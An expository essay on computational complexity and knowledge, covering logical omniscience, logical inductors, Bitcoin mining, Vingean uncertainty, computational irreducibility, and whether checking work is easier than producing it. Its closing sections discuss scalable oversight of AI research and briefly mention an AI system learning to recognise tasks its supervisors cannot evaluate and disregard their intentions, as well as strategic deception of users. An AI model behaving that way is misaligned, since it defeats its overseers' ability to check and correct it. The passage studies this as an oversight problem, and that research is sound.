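Treating your knowledge as just a list of the true sentences you know, whether or not their consequences are on it, is easy but does not explain why some sentences are on the list and others aren't. It seems more promising to include only the simple consequences, though it is hard to say which ones count as simple. You may never have thought about whether 83,190 is composite, but if someone asks, you can answer at once because it ends in 0. Yet you may well have learned that 91 is composite and still need a moment to remember it.

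Stalnaker found a more serious difficulty. Many people can quickly confirm that $43 \times 37 = 1{,}591$, for example by working out $(40 + 3)(40 - 3) = 1{,}600 - 9$. If asked for the prime factors of 1,591, the same people may be unable to answer. Yet on Hintikka's account the two questions have the same answer, since 43 and 37 are the prime factors of 1,591 in every possible situation. It isn't clear whether we should say these people know the factors.

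### Knowing how to answer

Aaronson proposes treating this kind of knowledge as an ability. When we ask whether someone knows calculus or Spanish, we are asking whether they can answer a large range of questions in a reasonable time. Stalnaker's two questions belong to different ranges. One is a multiplication problem, for which most people have a fast method, and the other is a factoring problem, for which nobody does. It is therefore not strange that someone can answer one and not the other.

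But abilities might also lead to omniscience. If you can compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ efficiently, you can also compute their sum efficiently, and combining abilities in this way might let you compute everything. In 1965 Alan Cobham found a set of rules that avoids this. Aaronson gives a version that starts with simple functions such as addition, multiplication and reading a single binary digit, along with a function that turns an $n$-digit binary number into one with about $n^2$ digits. We may apply one function to the result of another, and we may repeat a function a limited number of times, as long as its results never become longer than its inputs.

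If we apply these rules in every possible way, we get exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Raising one number to the power of another is not among them, because writing down the result may take exponentially many digits. Nobody knows whether finding prime factors is among them. If it isn't, a person could have every ability that follows from the rules and still be unable to factor large numbers.

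The first of Aaronson's three objections to his own proposal is that it makes learning a new method hard to explain. Primality testing was a polynomial-time problem long before anyone proved it in 2002, so a person with all of Cobham's functions would already have been able to test whether a number is prime. He replies that you can have an ability without knowing that you have it, either because you don't know the right algorithm or because you don't realise what it does. If P = NP, for example, anyone who can write Levin's universal search program can factor numbers in polynomial time without knowing it.

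This reply leaves a smaller version of the original problem, which is to explain how someone can have an algorithm without knowing all the facts about it. Aaronson still considers it progress. People may sometimes not know the factors of a large number because no fast method exists, rather than because they have overlooked one.

A second difficulty is that the same question belongs to many ranges. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to the range of testing arbitrary large numbers, which is hard to do by hand, and also to the range of testing numbers that end in 0, which is trivial. To know the answer, a person seems to need a fast method for some range that includes the question, and must also notice that the question belongs to it. The theory would then have to explain this noticing, which is itself a piece of knowledge.

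Polynomial time describes how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit, while people usually want to know about particular cases. Perfect play on an $n \times n$ chessboard takes exponential time as $n$ grows, which explains why knowing the rules isn't enough to play perfectly on every board. This explanation doesn't cover the ordinary 8 × 8 board, where perfect play takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps $10^{60}$, because any fixed number counts as polynomial. Aaronson relies here on his general defence of polynomial time, that it has mostly matched what is feasible in practice, although he thinks this match needs an explanation too.

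He does not claim to have solved the problem of logical omniscience, and writes that he has no idea whether a satisfying formal account of knowledge is possible. His proposal works best for questions of unlimited length, and is much less informative about what someone knows about a single number. Replacing knowledge with degrees of belief does not by itself avoid the problem, because the usual rules of probability require anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be just as certain of every digit of $p'$.

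## Forecasting an answer before it is computed

A random 1,000-bit number has about a 1 in 693 chance of being prime. By the prime number theorem, about one in every $\ln N$ numbers near a large number $N$ is prime, and $\ln 2^{1000} \approx 693$. So before testing 693,000 such numbers, we can forecast that roughly 1,000 of them will be prime, although we can't tell which ones.

A little computation improves the forecast for a particular number, because each division either finds a divisor, which shows that the number is not prime, or raises the chance that it is. If the number is odd, its chance of being prime rises to 1 in 347. If it is not divisible by 3 either, the chance is 1 in 231, and ruling out 5 makes it 1 in 185. Ruling out every prime divisor below a million raises it to about 1 in 28.

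### Random formulas

We can make similar forecasts about satisfiability. Suppose every bracket of a formula, usually called a clause, contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated or not by a coin toss. Any given assignment of true and false fails a clause with probability 1/8. With $n$ variables and $\alpha$ clauses per variable, the average number of solutions is therefore

$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha n}.$$

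If $\alpha$ is above about 5.19, this average shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so large formulas with that many clauses almost never have a solution.

The switch comes earlier. *Optimization and Physics* describes experiments in which large random formulas are almost always satisfiable below about 4.26 clauses per variable and almost always unsatisfiable above it. The average number of solutions is misleading because a few formulas have enormous numbers of them. With 300 variables and 1,500 clauses, the average is still about 2,000 solutions, but nearly all such formulas have none.

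Physicists estimated the threshold with the cavity method, which they had developed to study disordered magnets. *Threshold values of Random K-SAT from the cavity method* gives 4.267, but the method is not a proof. Lundow and Markström (2017), in *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, sampled formulas with up to 375 variables and concluded that the threshold is at most 4.262, assuming they are right about how their measurements change with $n$. The proven lower and upper bounds were 3.26 and 4.506 in 2002, according to *The random K-satisfiability problem*, and later work narrowed them to about 3.52 and 4.49. Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved that the cavity method gives the exact threshold when the number $k$ of entries in each clause is large enough. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) reviews this result.

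Counting clauses is enough to forecast that a random formula with 300 variables and 1,500 clauses is unsatisfiable, although nobody knows how to find short proofs of unsatisfiability for typical large formulas with five clauses per variable. The forecast is least useful near the threshold, where the chance of a solution is close to even and the formulas tend to be hardest to solve. It also depends on the clauses being random. If someone chose values for the variables first and then kept only clauses that those values satisfy, the formula would have a solution however many clauses it had.

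### Mining

Bitcoin, a digital currency, relies on a search whose duration is easier to forecast than its result. To add a block of transactions to the shared record, a computer must find a number that passes a test. It combines the number with the block's data, runs the combination through a scrambling function, and checks whether the output is below a target. Anyone can repeat the check almost instantly. Finding a number that passes took more than $10^{23}$ tries on average in 2025, and nobody knows a better method than trying one number after another. This scheme is called proof of work because a passing number is evidence that someone did the search.

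Bitcoin adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks to keep the average time between blocks at ten minutes. If each try is like an independent lottery draw, the chance that the next block takes longer than $t$ minutes is $e^{-t/10}$, or about 5% for half an hour. The chance of waiting another half hour is the same however long the miners have already waited, because failed tries bring them no closer to a passing number. The total time for many blocks is easier to forecast. If the miners' computing power doesn't change, 2,016 blocks should take 14 days, and the actual time will be within 15 hours of that about 95% of the time.

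These forecasts assume that the scrambling function's outputs behave like random draws, which nobody has proved. But if someone found and used a way to predict winning numbers, blocks would start to arrive early.

### Uncertainty about settled facts

Ordinary probability theory can describe the chance that a randomly drawn number is prime, but it has more trouble once the number is fixed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate the problem with the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't computed the digit might reasonably give this a probability of 10%. But if $A$ implies $B$, the rules of probability require $B$ to be at least as probable as $A$. If the digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and it must be as probable as "1 + 1 = 2". If the digit is not a 7, the statement must have probability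 0, so the rules don't allow 10% in either case.

The problem of logical omniscience also arises in betting. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, noted in 1967 that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π could fully obey Bayesian theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

A standard argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose you sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays \$1 if the digit is a 7. If it is a 7, you are certain to lose 90 cents. But only a bookmaker who knows the digit can reliably exploit this, and a better-informed bookmaker would also beat you on a horse race.

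The philosopher Ian Hacking concluded in 1967 that the rules should apply only to what a person knows. In his account, something is possible for you if you don't know that it is false, and you can know $A$ and know that $A$ implies $B$ without yet having concluded $B$. You may therefore give the digit a 10% chance of being a 7 until you work it out. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the rules until someone proves the implication leaves open what the probability should be before then. You could just as well give the 7 a 95% chance, as long as the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1.

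The statistician I. J. Good had written about the same difficulty since 1950. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking alone. For example, trial division by 3 and 5 changes the probability that a fixed number is prime. Good also applied the idea to chess programs. A program's estimate of its chance of winning can change as it searches further ahead from the same position. But describing how these probabilities change does not settle which ones are reasonable.

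### A market in unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues looked for a standard that would rule out 95% for the digit of π without requiring anyone to compute it. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price each day is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow but reliable process publishes theorems. By day $n$, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

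Traders buy and sell at the market's prices. Each trader is a program that computes its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the proof appears, every share is worth \$1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day and its total profit grows without limit, while it risked only the money it spent before the proof.

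The general definition of exploitation also covers statements that nobody has proved or refuted yet. Each day, we value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to statements that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and assignments, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. If no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, the market's prices form a logical inductor.

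Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can compute such prices.

1. The algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders and takes more of them into account each day.
2. It scales down their trades so that none can lose more than a fixed budget, and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on traders further down the list.
3. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever statements turn out to be true.

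Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change gradually as prices change. Suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would profit whatever the price was. But a trader that has to shift gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price, and the market can choose that price.

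If a polynomial-time program can write down a series of theorems, the market eventually assigns each new one a high price, even if its proof is too long to have appeared. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. For all large $n$, the price of "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" will be close to \$1 by day $n$, perhaps long before anyone could finish running the program. Otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced shares and profit when the proofs appeared.

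For statements without a pattern that traders can use, the price approaches the frequency with which they are true. Suppose each statement is that a particular digit of π is a 7, and the digits are so far out that nobody can compute them in time. Suppose also that a tenth of the statements are true, and that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different long-run fraction of true statements. Then the prices approach 10 cents. If they repeatedly fell to 8 cents, a trader could buy each time and gain an average of 2 cents a share, and if they repeatedly rose to 12 cents, it could sell. So the market's forecast approaches the one we make by treating the digits as random.

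This result is about the long run, and prices can look badly wrong for a long time when many statements depend on the same fact. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series in which one hard-to-predict digit determines whether a billion consecutive statements are true. A price of 50 cents for each is reasonable, but all of them may turn out to be true.

There is also no computable rule that gives, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the market's price for that theorem stays within that margin of \$1. Such a rule would let a computer determine which statements are provable, which is known to be impossible.

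The algorithm is also extremely slow. It has to consider every consistent way of assigning true and false to the statements traded so far, and each new statement can double the number of assignments. A "day" may therefore take longer than computing the answer to that day's question, so forecasts that are many days ahead of the published proofs don't necessarily save work. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical". The account gives a reason for the 10% forecast, but anyone betting on a distant digit of π would do better to assume that the digits look random.

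### Expecting the stronger player to win

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, named a kind of uncertainty after Vinge: when we face a much more capable player, we become less sure of the next move but more sure of the final result.

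The essay *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. This is similar to the argument that a fast way of guessing solutions is already a way of finding them. Some moves are still predictable, since a player in check may have only one legal reply. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, we can already know the best play and predict it perfectly.

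The essay introduces an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show that the result of a game can be easier to predict than the moves. For each position, you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but you should expect very different results. If you always give a 5% chance to moves that are in fact terrible, because you can't tell that they are, RandomBlue will make at least one of them in 87% of 40-move games, whereas when Deep Blue makes a move that looks terrible to you, you have probably missed something.

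The same applies to human players. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either player. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only his prediction of who will win.

That expectation can come entirely from past results. Chess ratings are calculated from wins, draws and losses, and under the usual Elo system, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

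$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. Someone who doesn't know how a knight moves can calculate this. It works because the rules of chess define who has won, so the results can be recorded without judging any of the moves. It also assumes that both players want to win. If someone programmed a strong chess computer to lose, we should expect it to lose.

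A forecast based on results doesn't show that any particular move is good, because a player can make a bad move and still win if the opponent fails to punish it. Its reliability also depends on the record behind it. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, by four points to two, so their earlier games gave little reason to expect its victory in the rematch. Even a forecast based on a long record can be wrong if the record doesn't include the right kind of opponent. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program that was stronger than any professional, by exploiting a weakness that researchers had found using another program.

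### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used diagonalisation to show that no single program can forecast the behaviour of every other program in much less time than it takes to run them. The result is now called the time hierarchy theorem.

Suppose a forecaster can read any program of $n$ symbols and determine, in $n^2$ steps, whether the program will output "yes" within $n^3$ steps when given its own code as input. We can then write a contrary program that passes its input to the forecaster and outputs the opposite of the forecast. If we pad the contrary program with enough meaningless symbols, its length $n$ becomes so large that it finishes within $n^3$ steps when given its own code. Its output then contradicts the forecast, so no such forecaster exists.

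More generally, computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. Some problems take more than $n^2$ steps but can be solved in $n^3$, and some can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. An example of the second kind is determining whether a given program stops within $t$ steps, where $t$ may have hundreds of digits. All of this has been proven, unlike the belief that P ≠ NP.

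The theorem guarantees only that a fast forecaster fails on some programs, and it may be right about nearly all the programs that people write. The theorem also doesn't show that factoring or subset sums are hard, because it doesn't identify them as problems that need the extra time. It can't rule out a shortcut for a single computation either, since some short program prints the result.

### Computational irreducibility

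In the 1980s, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram conjectured much more broadly that for most systems that develop in steps, there is no way to find the state after $n$ steps without going through the steps before it. He called this computational irreducibility. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the previous one.

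Some automata do have shortcuts. In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, the row has exactly two black cells, one at each end, after any number of steps that is a power of 2, such as 1,048,576. In Rule 30, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. From the same start, the middle cell is black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and no simple pattern is apparent. In 2019 Wolfram offered \$10,000 for determining whether finding the $n$th colour always takes at least about $n$ steps of work.

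The time hierarchy theorem supports part of his claim. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that Rule 110, another automaton, can run any program with only a polynomial slowdown, so by the theorem no method can predict Rule 110 quickly for every starting row and every number of steps. But this doesn't apply to Rule 30 starting from one black cell, where only the number of steps varies. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that the usual classes of running time don't apply to a machine with a fixed input, whereas Wolfram's question still does. It also says Wolfram's work doesn't make clear whether shortcuts don't exist or are just unknown.

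Taken literally, the claim that we must go through every step is false for all cellular automata. A cell's colour two steps later depends on only five cells, so a table with 32 entries lets us skip every other row. This saves little work, so a sensible definition should not count an automaton as reducible because of it. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) criticises Wolfram's definition for not being robust to such shortcuts. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) proposes that a process is irreducible if every way of computing step $n$ must follow approximately the same path as computing all the steps in order. It also cites earlier work suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how we represent the problem.

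Even a process with no shortcut to its exact state may have properties that are easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped the cells of automata into blocks and looked for simpler rules that describe how the blocks change. They succeeded for some automata in each of Wolfram's four classes of behaviour, including the two in which he expected most automata to be irreducible. Some of these coarser descriptions were predictable even though the full automaton seemed not to be. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that physicists rarely need the exact state of every part of a system, so irreducibility doesn't make physics hopeless. Their method discards details within the blocks, though, so it doesn't help to predict the colour of a particular cell.

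## When an answer is easy to produce and hard to check

Checking an answer was easier than finding one for nearly every problem discussed so far, partly because most of them belong to NP, which contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. Outside NP, an answer can be easy to produce but hard, or even impossible, to check.

### One easy answer among many

A search problem is easy to solve if a fast procedure finds a right answer whenever one exists, and easy to verify if a fast procedure can tell whether any proposed answer is right. Vadhan (2021) points out in *The P vs. NP Problem* that a problem can be easy to solve without being easy to verify. One answer may be easy to find while others are hard or even impossible to check.

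Suppose the task is to write a computer program that eventually stops. A one-line program that prints "hello" is correct. But a verifier must handle any program submitted, including one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. To reject that program, we would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it stops. If a program stops, running it will eventually confirm this, but no general method can calculate in advance how long we might have to wait.

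This doesn't contradict P being contained in NP, because a yes-or-no question has only one right answer, which a verifier can compute. For a search problem, if we know that the solver's method is correct and makes no random choices, we can also run it ourselves and accept only the answer it gives. We would then reject other right answers, but never accept a wrong one.

Random choices can make an answer easy to produce and hard to check. A computer can quickly produce a number with exactly two prime factors by picking two random 300-digit primes and multiplying them. There is no known fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has two prime factors rather than three. The difference is hard to see even in small numbers, such as 8,633, which is 89 × 97, and 8,671, which is 13 × 23 × 29. The two primes would serve as a certificate, so the check is hard only if whoever made the number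 keeps them secret.

### Random strings

In other cases there is no certificate. If we toss a coin a million times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the resulting string almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A description here is a program, written as a string of bits in some fixed programming language, that prints the string and stops. A million zeros have a very short description, and so do the first million binary digits of π, although they look random.

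We can show by counting that short descriptions are rare. There are $2^n$ possible results of $n$ tosses, and the number of programs shorter than $n - 20$ bits is at most

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{n-21} = 2^{n-20} - 1.$$

There are fewer than $2^{n-20}$ programs shorter than $n - 20$ bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in $2^{20}$ of the $n$-bit strings has a description that short. Before tossing a fair coin $n$ times, we can therefore predict that the resulting string will have no description shorter than $n - 20$ bits, with less than a one in a million chance of being wrong.

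The prediction is harder to confirm than to make. If the string does have a short description, the program that prints it is evidence of this. Proving that a long string has no short description is harder. A formal system is a list of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. Gregory Chaitin proved in the early 1970s that for any fixed formal system that proves only true statements, there is some number $L$ such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has no description shorter than $L$ bits. The proof has three steps.

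1. We write a program that goes through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it finds one showing that some string has no description shorter than $L$ bits. The program then prints that string and stops.
2. The program has to contain the axioms, the rules and the instructions for the search. Suppose they take up 10,000 bits. It also has to contain the number $L$. If $L$ is 11,000, that adds 14 bits, for a total of 10,014.
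3. If the search ever succeeded, the program would be a 10,014-bit description of a string that provably has no description shorter than 11,000 bits. Since the system proves only true statements, this cannot happen, so no such proof exists.

After 20,000 tosses, we can be more than 99.9999% sure that the string has no description shorter than 19,980 bits, but this system can never prove it. A stronger system would only raise the limit, because the same argument would apply to it with a larger $L$. We could add an axiom stating that our string has no short description. But the axiom would have to contain the string, which would make the system about 20,000 bits longer, and we would have no proof that the axiom was true.

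Our confidence comes from knowing how the string was made. If a stranger sends us a million bits and claims they came from coin tosses, the counting argument doesn't apply if the stranger is lying. The bits could have come from Blum and Micali's generator. The seed and a short program would then describe all of them, but nobody knows a feasible test that would reveal this.

Claude Shannon used a similar counting argument in 1949 to show that almost every yes-or-no function of $n$ bits needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with $n$. Tossing coins to fill in a function's table of values will therefore almost always produce such a function. But proving that a particular function needs circuits this large is very difficult, as attempts to prove P ≠ NP with circuits have shown.

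### Shortest tours and other claims of absence

Claims that something is the best possible can also be hard to check. Suppose roads of these lengths join four towns, A, B, C and D:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| B | | 4 | 8 |
| C | | | 5 |

The tour A–B–C–D–A has length 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18. To check that a tour is within some limit, we add up its distances and make sure it visits every town, as course notes from the University of Washington explain. To check that no tour is shorter, we have to rule out all the others. There are only two others with four towns, of lengths 23 and 25, but there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ tours with 20 towns.

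Sometimes a short argument rules out all shorter tours at once. Every tour uses two roads at each town, so its length is at least half the total we get by adding up the two shortest roads at every town. In the example, the two shortest roads add up to 9 at A, 7 at B, 9 at C and 11 at D. The total is 36, so no tour can be shorter than 18, which is the length of ours.

On other maps, this argument gives a lower limit well below the length of the shortest tour. Take two groups of three towns, with roads of length 1 within each group and length 100 between the groups. The argument shows only that a tour has length at least 6, but every tour must cross between the groups at least twice, so the shortest has length 204. Programs that solve such problems keep adding arguments like the crossing one until the lower limit equals the length of the best tour they have found. For some maps this may take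 exponentially many steps. Nobody knows of a type of short certificate that works for every map. If one existed, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate too.

People may find the shortest tour long before anyone can prove that it is the shortest. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip with a method that improves tours step by step but doesn't show whether they are the shortest. The proof that no shorter tour exists, completed in 2006, took more than 136 years of processor time.

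"No tour is shorter", "no choice of values satisfies this formula" and "this program has no security hole" are all claims that something does not exist. One counterexample would refute any of them, and is often quick to check. A failed search for a counterexample may be good evidence, but it proves the claim only if it covers every possibility.

### Outsourcing

The difficulty of checking matters to anyone who pays others to do work they couldn't do themselves. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how much of their own research they could hand over to AI. Part of the disagreement is about whether work is generally easier to check than to produce.

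Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argued that people who think a lot about P versus NP wrongly conclude that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. The conjecture is only about problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample was the task of writing a program that stops, which is easy to do but hard to check in general.

One commenter replied that most people believe checking is easier than producing because of everyday experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The commenter compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough is harder than making a twelve-inch pile, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly,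 a customer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back. Another commenter suggested asking for a proof along with the program, and rejecting both if the proof is too hard to follow.

Many websites avoid a hard checking problem by limiting what users can submit. Some HTML, the code that web pages are written in, is harmful, and it is hard to be sure that a given piece is safe. So these sites refuse HTML from their users and accept only a simpler notation for things like headings and bold text. They turn away a lot of harmless HTML, but they no longer have to work out which HTML is safe.

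A defender of the post answered that asking again doesn't help against a supplier who is looking for work that will fool the customer. The defender argued that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. The critic replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if making a mistake carried the same penalty.

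They also argued about secure software. The critic agreed that verifying that an arbitrary program is secure is much harder than writing a secure one, because the checker has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. But once someone points out the flaw, which an AI system could do, confirming it is usually easy. The critic had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, whose participants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they knew where it was.

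The defender considered this weak evidence, because people would tend to miss the flaws that are hardest to confirm. That is a fair objection to relying on known examples, but a claimed security hole in software can also be tested without anyone following an argument, by using it to break in. Another commenter raised a bigger difficulty, which is that fixing every flaw an assistant points out doesn't show that none are left.

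### Products with flaws that buyers miss

Wentworth (2024) claimed in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that if he researched almost any object he had bought in depth, such as a keyboard, a chair or a refrigerator, he would find flaws that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. In the comments, he described often getting a sore neck at his desk because the chair and screen were badly positioned. He adjusted to them without noticing, and the pain came only later.

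He expected the same to happen with research done by AI systems. If people don't understand what they want or what to pay attention to, the work will have flaws they miss. He contrasted this with the view he attributed to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, that verifying solutions is generally easy and that delegation therefore works.

Several commenters thought this misdescribed Christiano's view. One said that Christiano regards hiring as hard because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. Another, who claimed to share Christiano's view, distinguished "checking is easier than producing" from "checking is easy". A food container may well have flaws its owner will never discover, but this counts against the first claim only if making a better container from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Others pointed out that they could tell whether a bottle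 was watertight or a pepper grinder worked, though they could make neither. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the larger example of a website like Instagram, whose code may take a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly verify whether the site works properly.

A visitor can see that a website works without knowing whether it keeps passwords safe. A comment supporting Wentworth's position describes a customer who hires a contractor to write part of an app. Software tools can prove that code meets a specification, an exact statement of what the code should do. But writing the specification may take as much work as writing the code, and the customer may not know what they want precisely enough to write it.

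The same comment described choosing the best refrigerator for one's long-term values as a problem outside NP. Another reader objected that this confuses two kinds of difficulty. Counting the solutions of a formula is probably outside NP, but we can at least describe a slow procedure for it. Nobody can write down a procedure for choosing the best refrigerator, because nobody has said exactly what "best" means. This objection seems right, and it limits what complexity theory can contribute to the dispute, since faster computers or cleverer certificates would help with the counting problem but not with an undefined goal.

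### Help with finding flaws

Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. People can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, or choose a smartphone they could never build. He accepts exceptions, especially in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He cares most about whether the principle holds for the work we want done, and he believes it does for academic research, including alignment research.

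Leike expects people to have help with the checking. If a language model writes a large program, a person will probably miss some bugs. If a second model identifies a faulty line and an input that makes it fail, the person only has to confirm that one bug. Leike divides tasks into levels by how much help people need to judge the work. On level one, they can judge it reliably by themselves. On level two, they need an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and on level three, an assistant trained on level-two tasks.

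For research, level two would cover work without any flaw that people could confirm once someone pointed it out. Level three would cover work that no argument free of such flaws could refute. An audience member compared these levels to the polynomial hierarchy, the sequence of classes built on top of NP. The comparison fits quite well because each level adds another "every" or "some". Work is acceptable on level two if every proposed flaw fails the check, and on level three if every proposed refutation has some flaw that people can confirm.

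The scheme relies on assistants that find the flaws. People can easily confirm a bug that an assistant reports, but when it reports none, they can't confirm in the same way that none exist. Leike acknowledges that it is hard to know when to trust an assistant. A system might even learn to recognise tasks that its supervisors can't evaluate, and disregard their intentions on those. He proposed measuring how much assistance helps by planting known flaws and seeing whether people find more of them with it, and an early experiment of this kind with summaries found that they did. Another approach is to have two systems argue against each other, and debates between two provers are a formal version of this.

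### What can be checked, and what can be refused

Much of the dispute is about how many of the important properties can be checked. Wentworth agrees that properties that are easy to check are usually easy to outsource, but he argues that one hard-to-check property is enough to block the whole plan if people will die without it. One of his examples is whether an AI system is strategically deceiving its users. A critic in the same discussion thought that many forms of deception could be detected, and that catching the simpler ones would help researchers understand the others and adjust the training.

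Even a small rate of undetected flaws matters if every part has to work. One comment gives the example of a product with 100 parts, each made by a different worker, that fails if any part is faulty. If each part independently has a 1% chance of a fault that its check misses, the product works only 37% of the time. If the workers instead made 100 separate products with the same fault rate, 99 would work on average. Similarly, catching some fraud is useful even if other cases go undetected, because it reduces the total loss and discourages some of the culprits.

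It also matters whether a buyer can safely refuse an answer they can't check. A buyer can reject a program that might never stop, because it is easy to write another that obviously stops. But a firm that needs the shortest delivery route may find no supplier who can prove that theirs is the shortest. For deliveries, a good route without the proof is usually fine. If an AI system could do irreversible harm, refusing it may be the only safe choice, but that may be difficult if competitors are willing to go ahead.

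Buyers also have to notice when they have a reason to refuse. One commenter noted that a reviewer who can't follow a piece of code can ask for an explanation or a simpler version. Code that the reviewer wrongly believes they understand is more dangerous. The commenter thought this was rare with good reviewers, while Wentworth thinks most purchases are of this kind. Neither gives a count, which would require researching many different products in depth, as acknowledged in the discussion under Wentworth's post.

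Some flaws show up only after many years. Another commenter, an engineer with 45 years of experience, listed ideas that seemed good until people had built and sold them, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil. The oil went on sale as a cooking fat in 1911, and cooks could easily tell that it was cheap, kept well and made good pastry. Large studies linked its trans fats to heart disease only in the 1990s.

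## Checking a computation without repeating it

Sometimes a buyer can't judge the result of a computation, such as a large matrix product or a reply from a language model. The buyer could check it by repeating the computation, but then the supplier would be unnecessary. A checker who makes random choices and asks questions can often do far less work, even when the answer has no known short certificate. The checker must accept a small chance of being fooled, called the soundness error.

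### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices $A$ and $B$, the schoolbook method combines each row of $A$ with each column of $B$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The entry 19, for example, is $1 \times 5 + 2 \times 7$. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices this way takes $n$ multiplications for each of the $n^2$ entries, or $10^{12}$ in total when $n = 10{,}000$.

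Suppose a supplier claims that the product is $C$. Computing 20 entries of $AB$ to compare with $C$ takes only 200,000 multiplications, but we would almost certainly miss a single wrong entry among the 100 million in $C$. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that involves every entry of $C$. We choose a column $r$ of $n$ random zeros and ones, compute $Br$, multiply $A$ by the result, and compare this with $Cr$. If $AB = C$, the two columns always agree.

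Suppose the supplier's $C$ has 51 where the example has 50. With $r = (0, 1)$, we get $Br = (6, 8)$ and $A(Br) = (22, 50)$, but $Cr = (22, 51)$, so the check detects the error. It also detects the error with $r = (1, 1)$. The other two choices, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, multiply the second column of $C$ by 0, so the check fails to detect the error.

A wrong product of any size fails the test at least half the time. Suppose the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is wrong, and we have tossed the coins for every position of $r$ except the $j$th. Changing that last position from 0 to 1 adds the true entry to one side of the comparison in row $i$ and the false entry to the other. These entries differ, so the two sides can agree for at most one of the two equally likely values.

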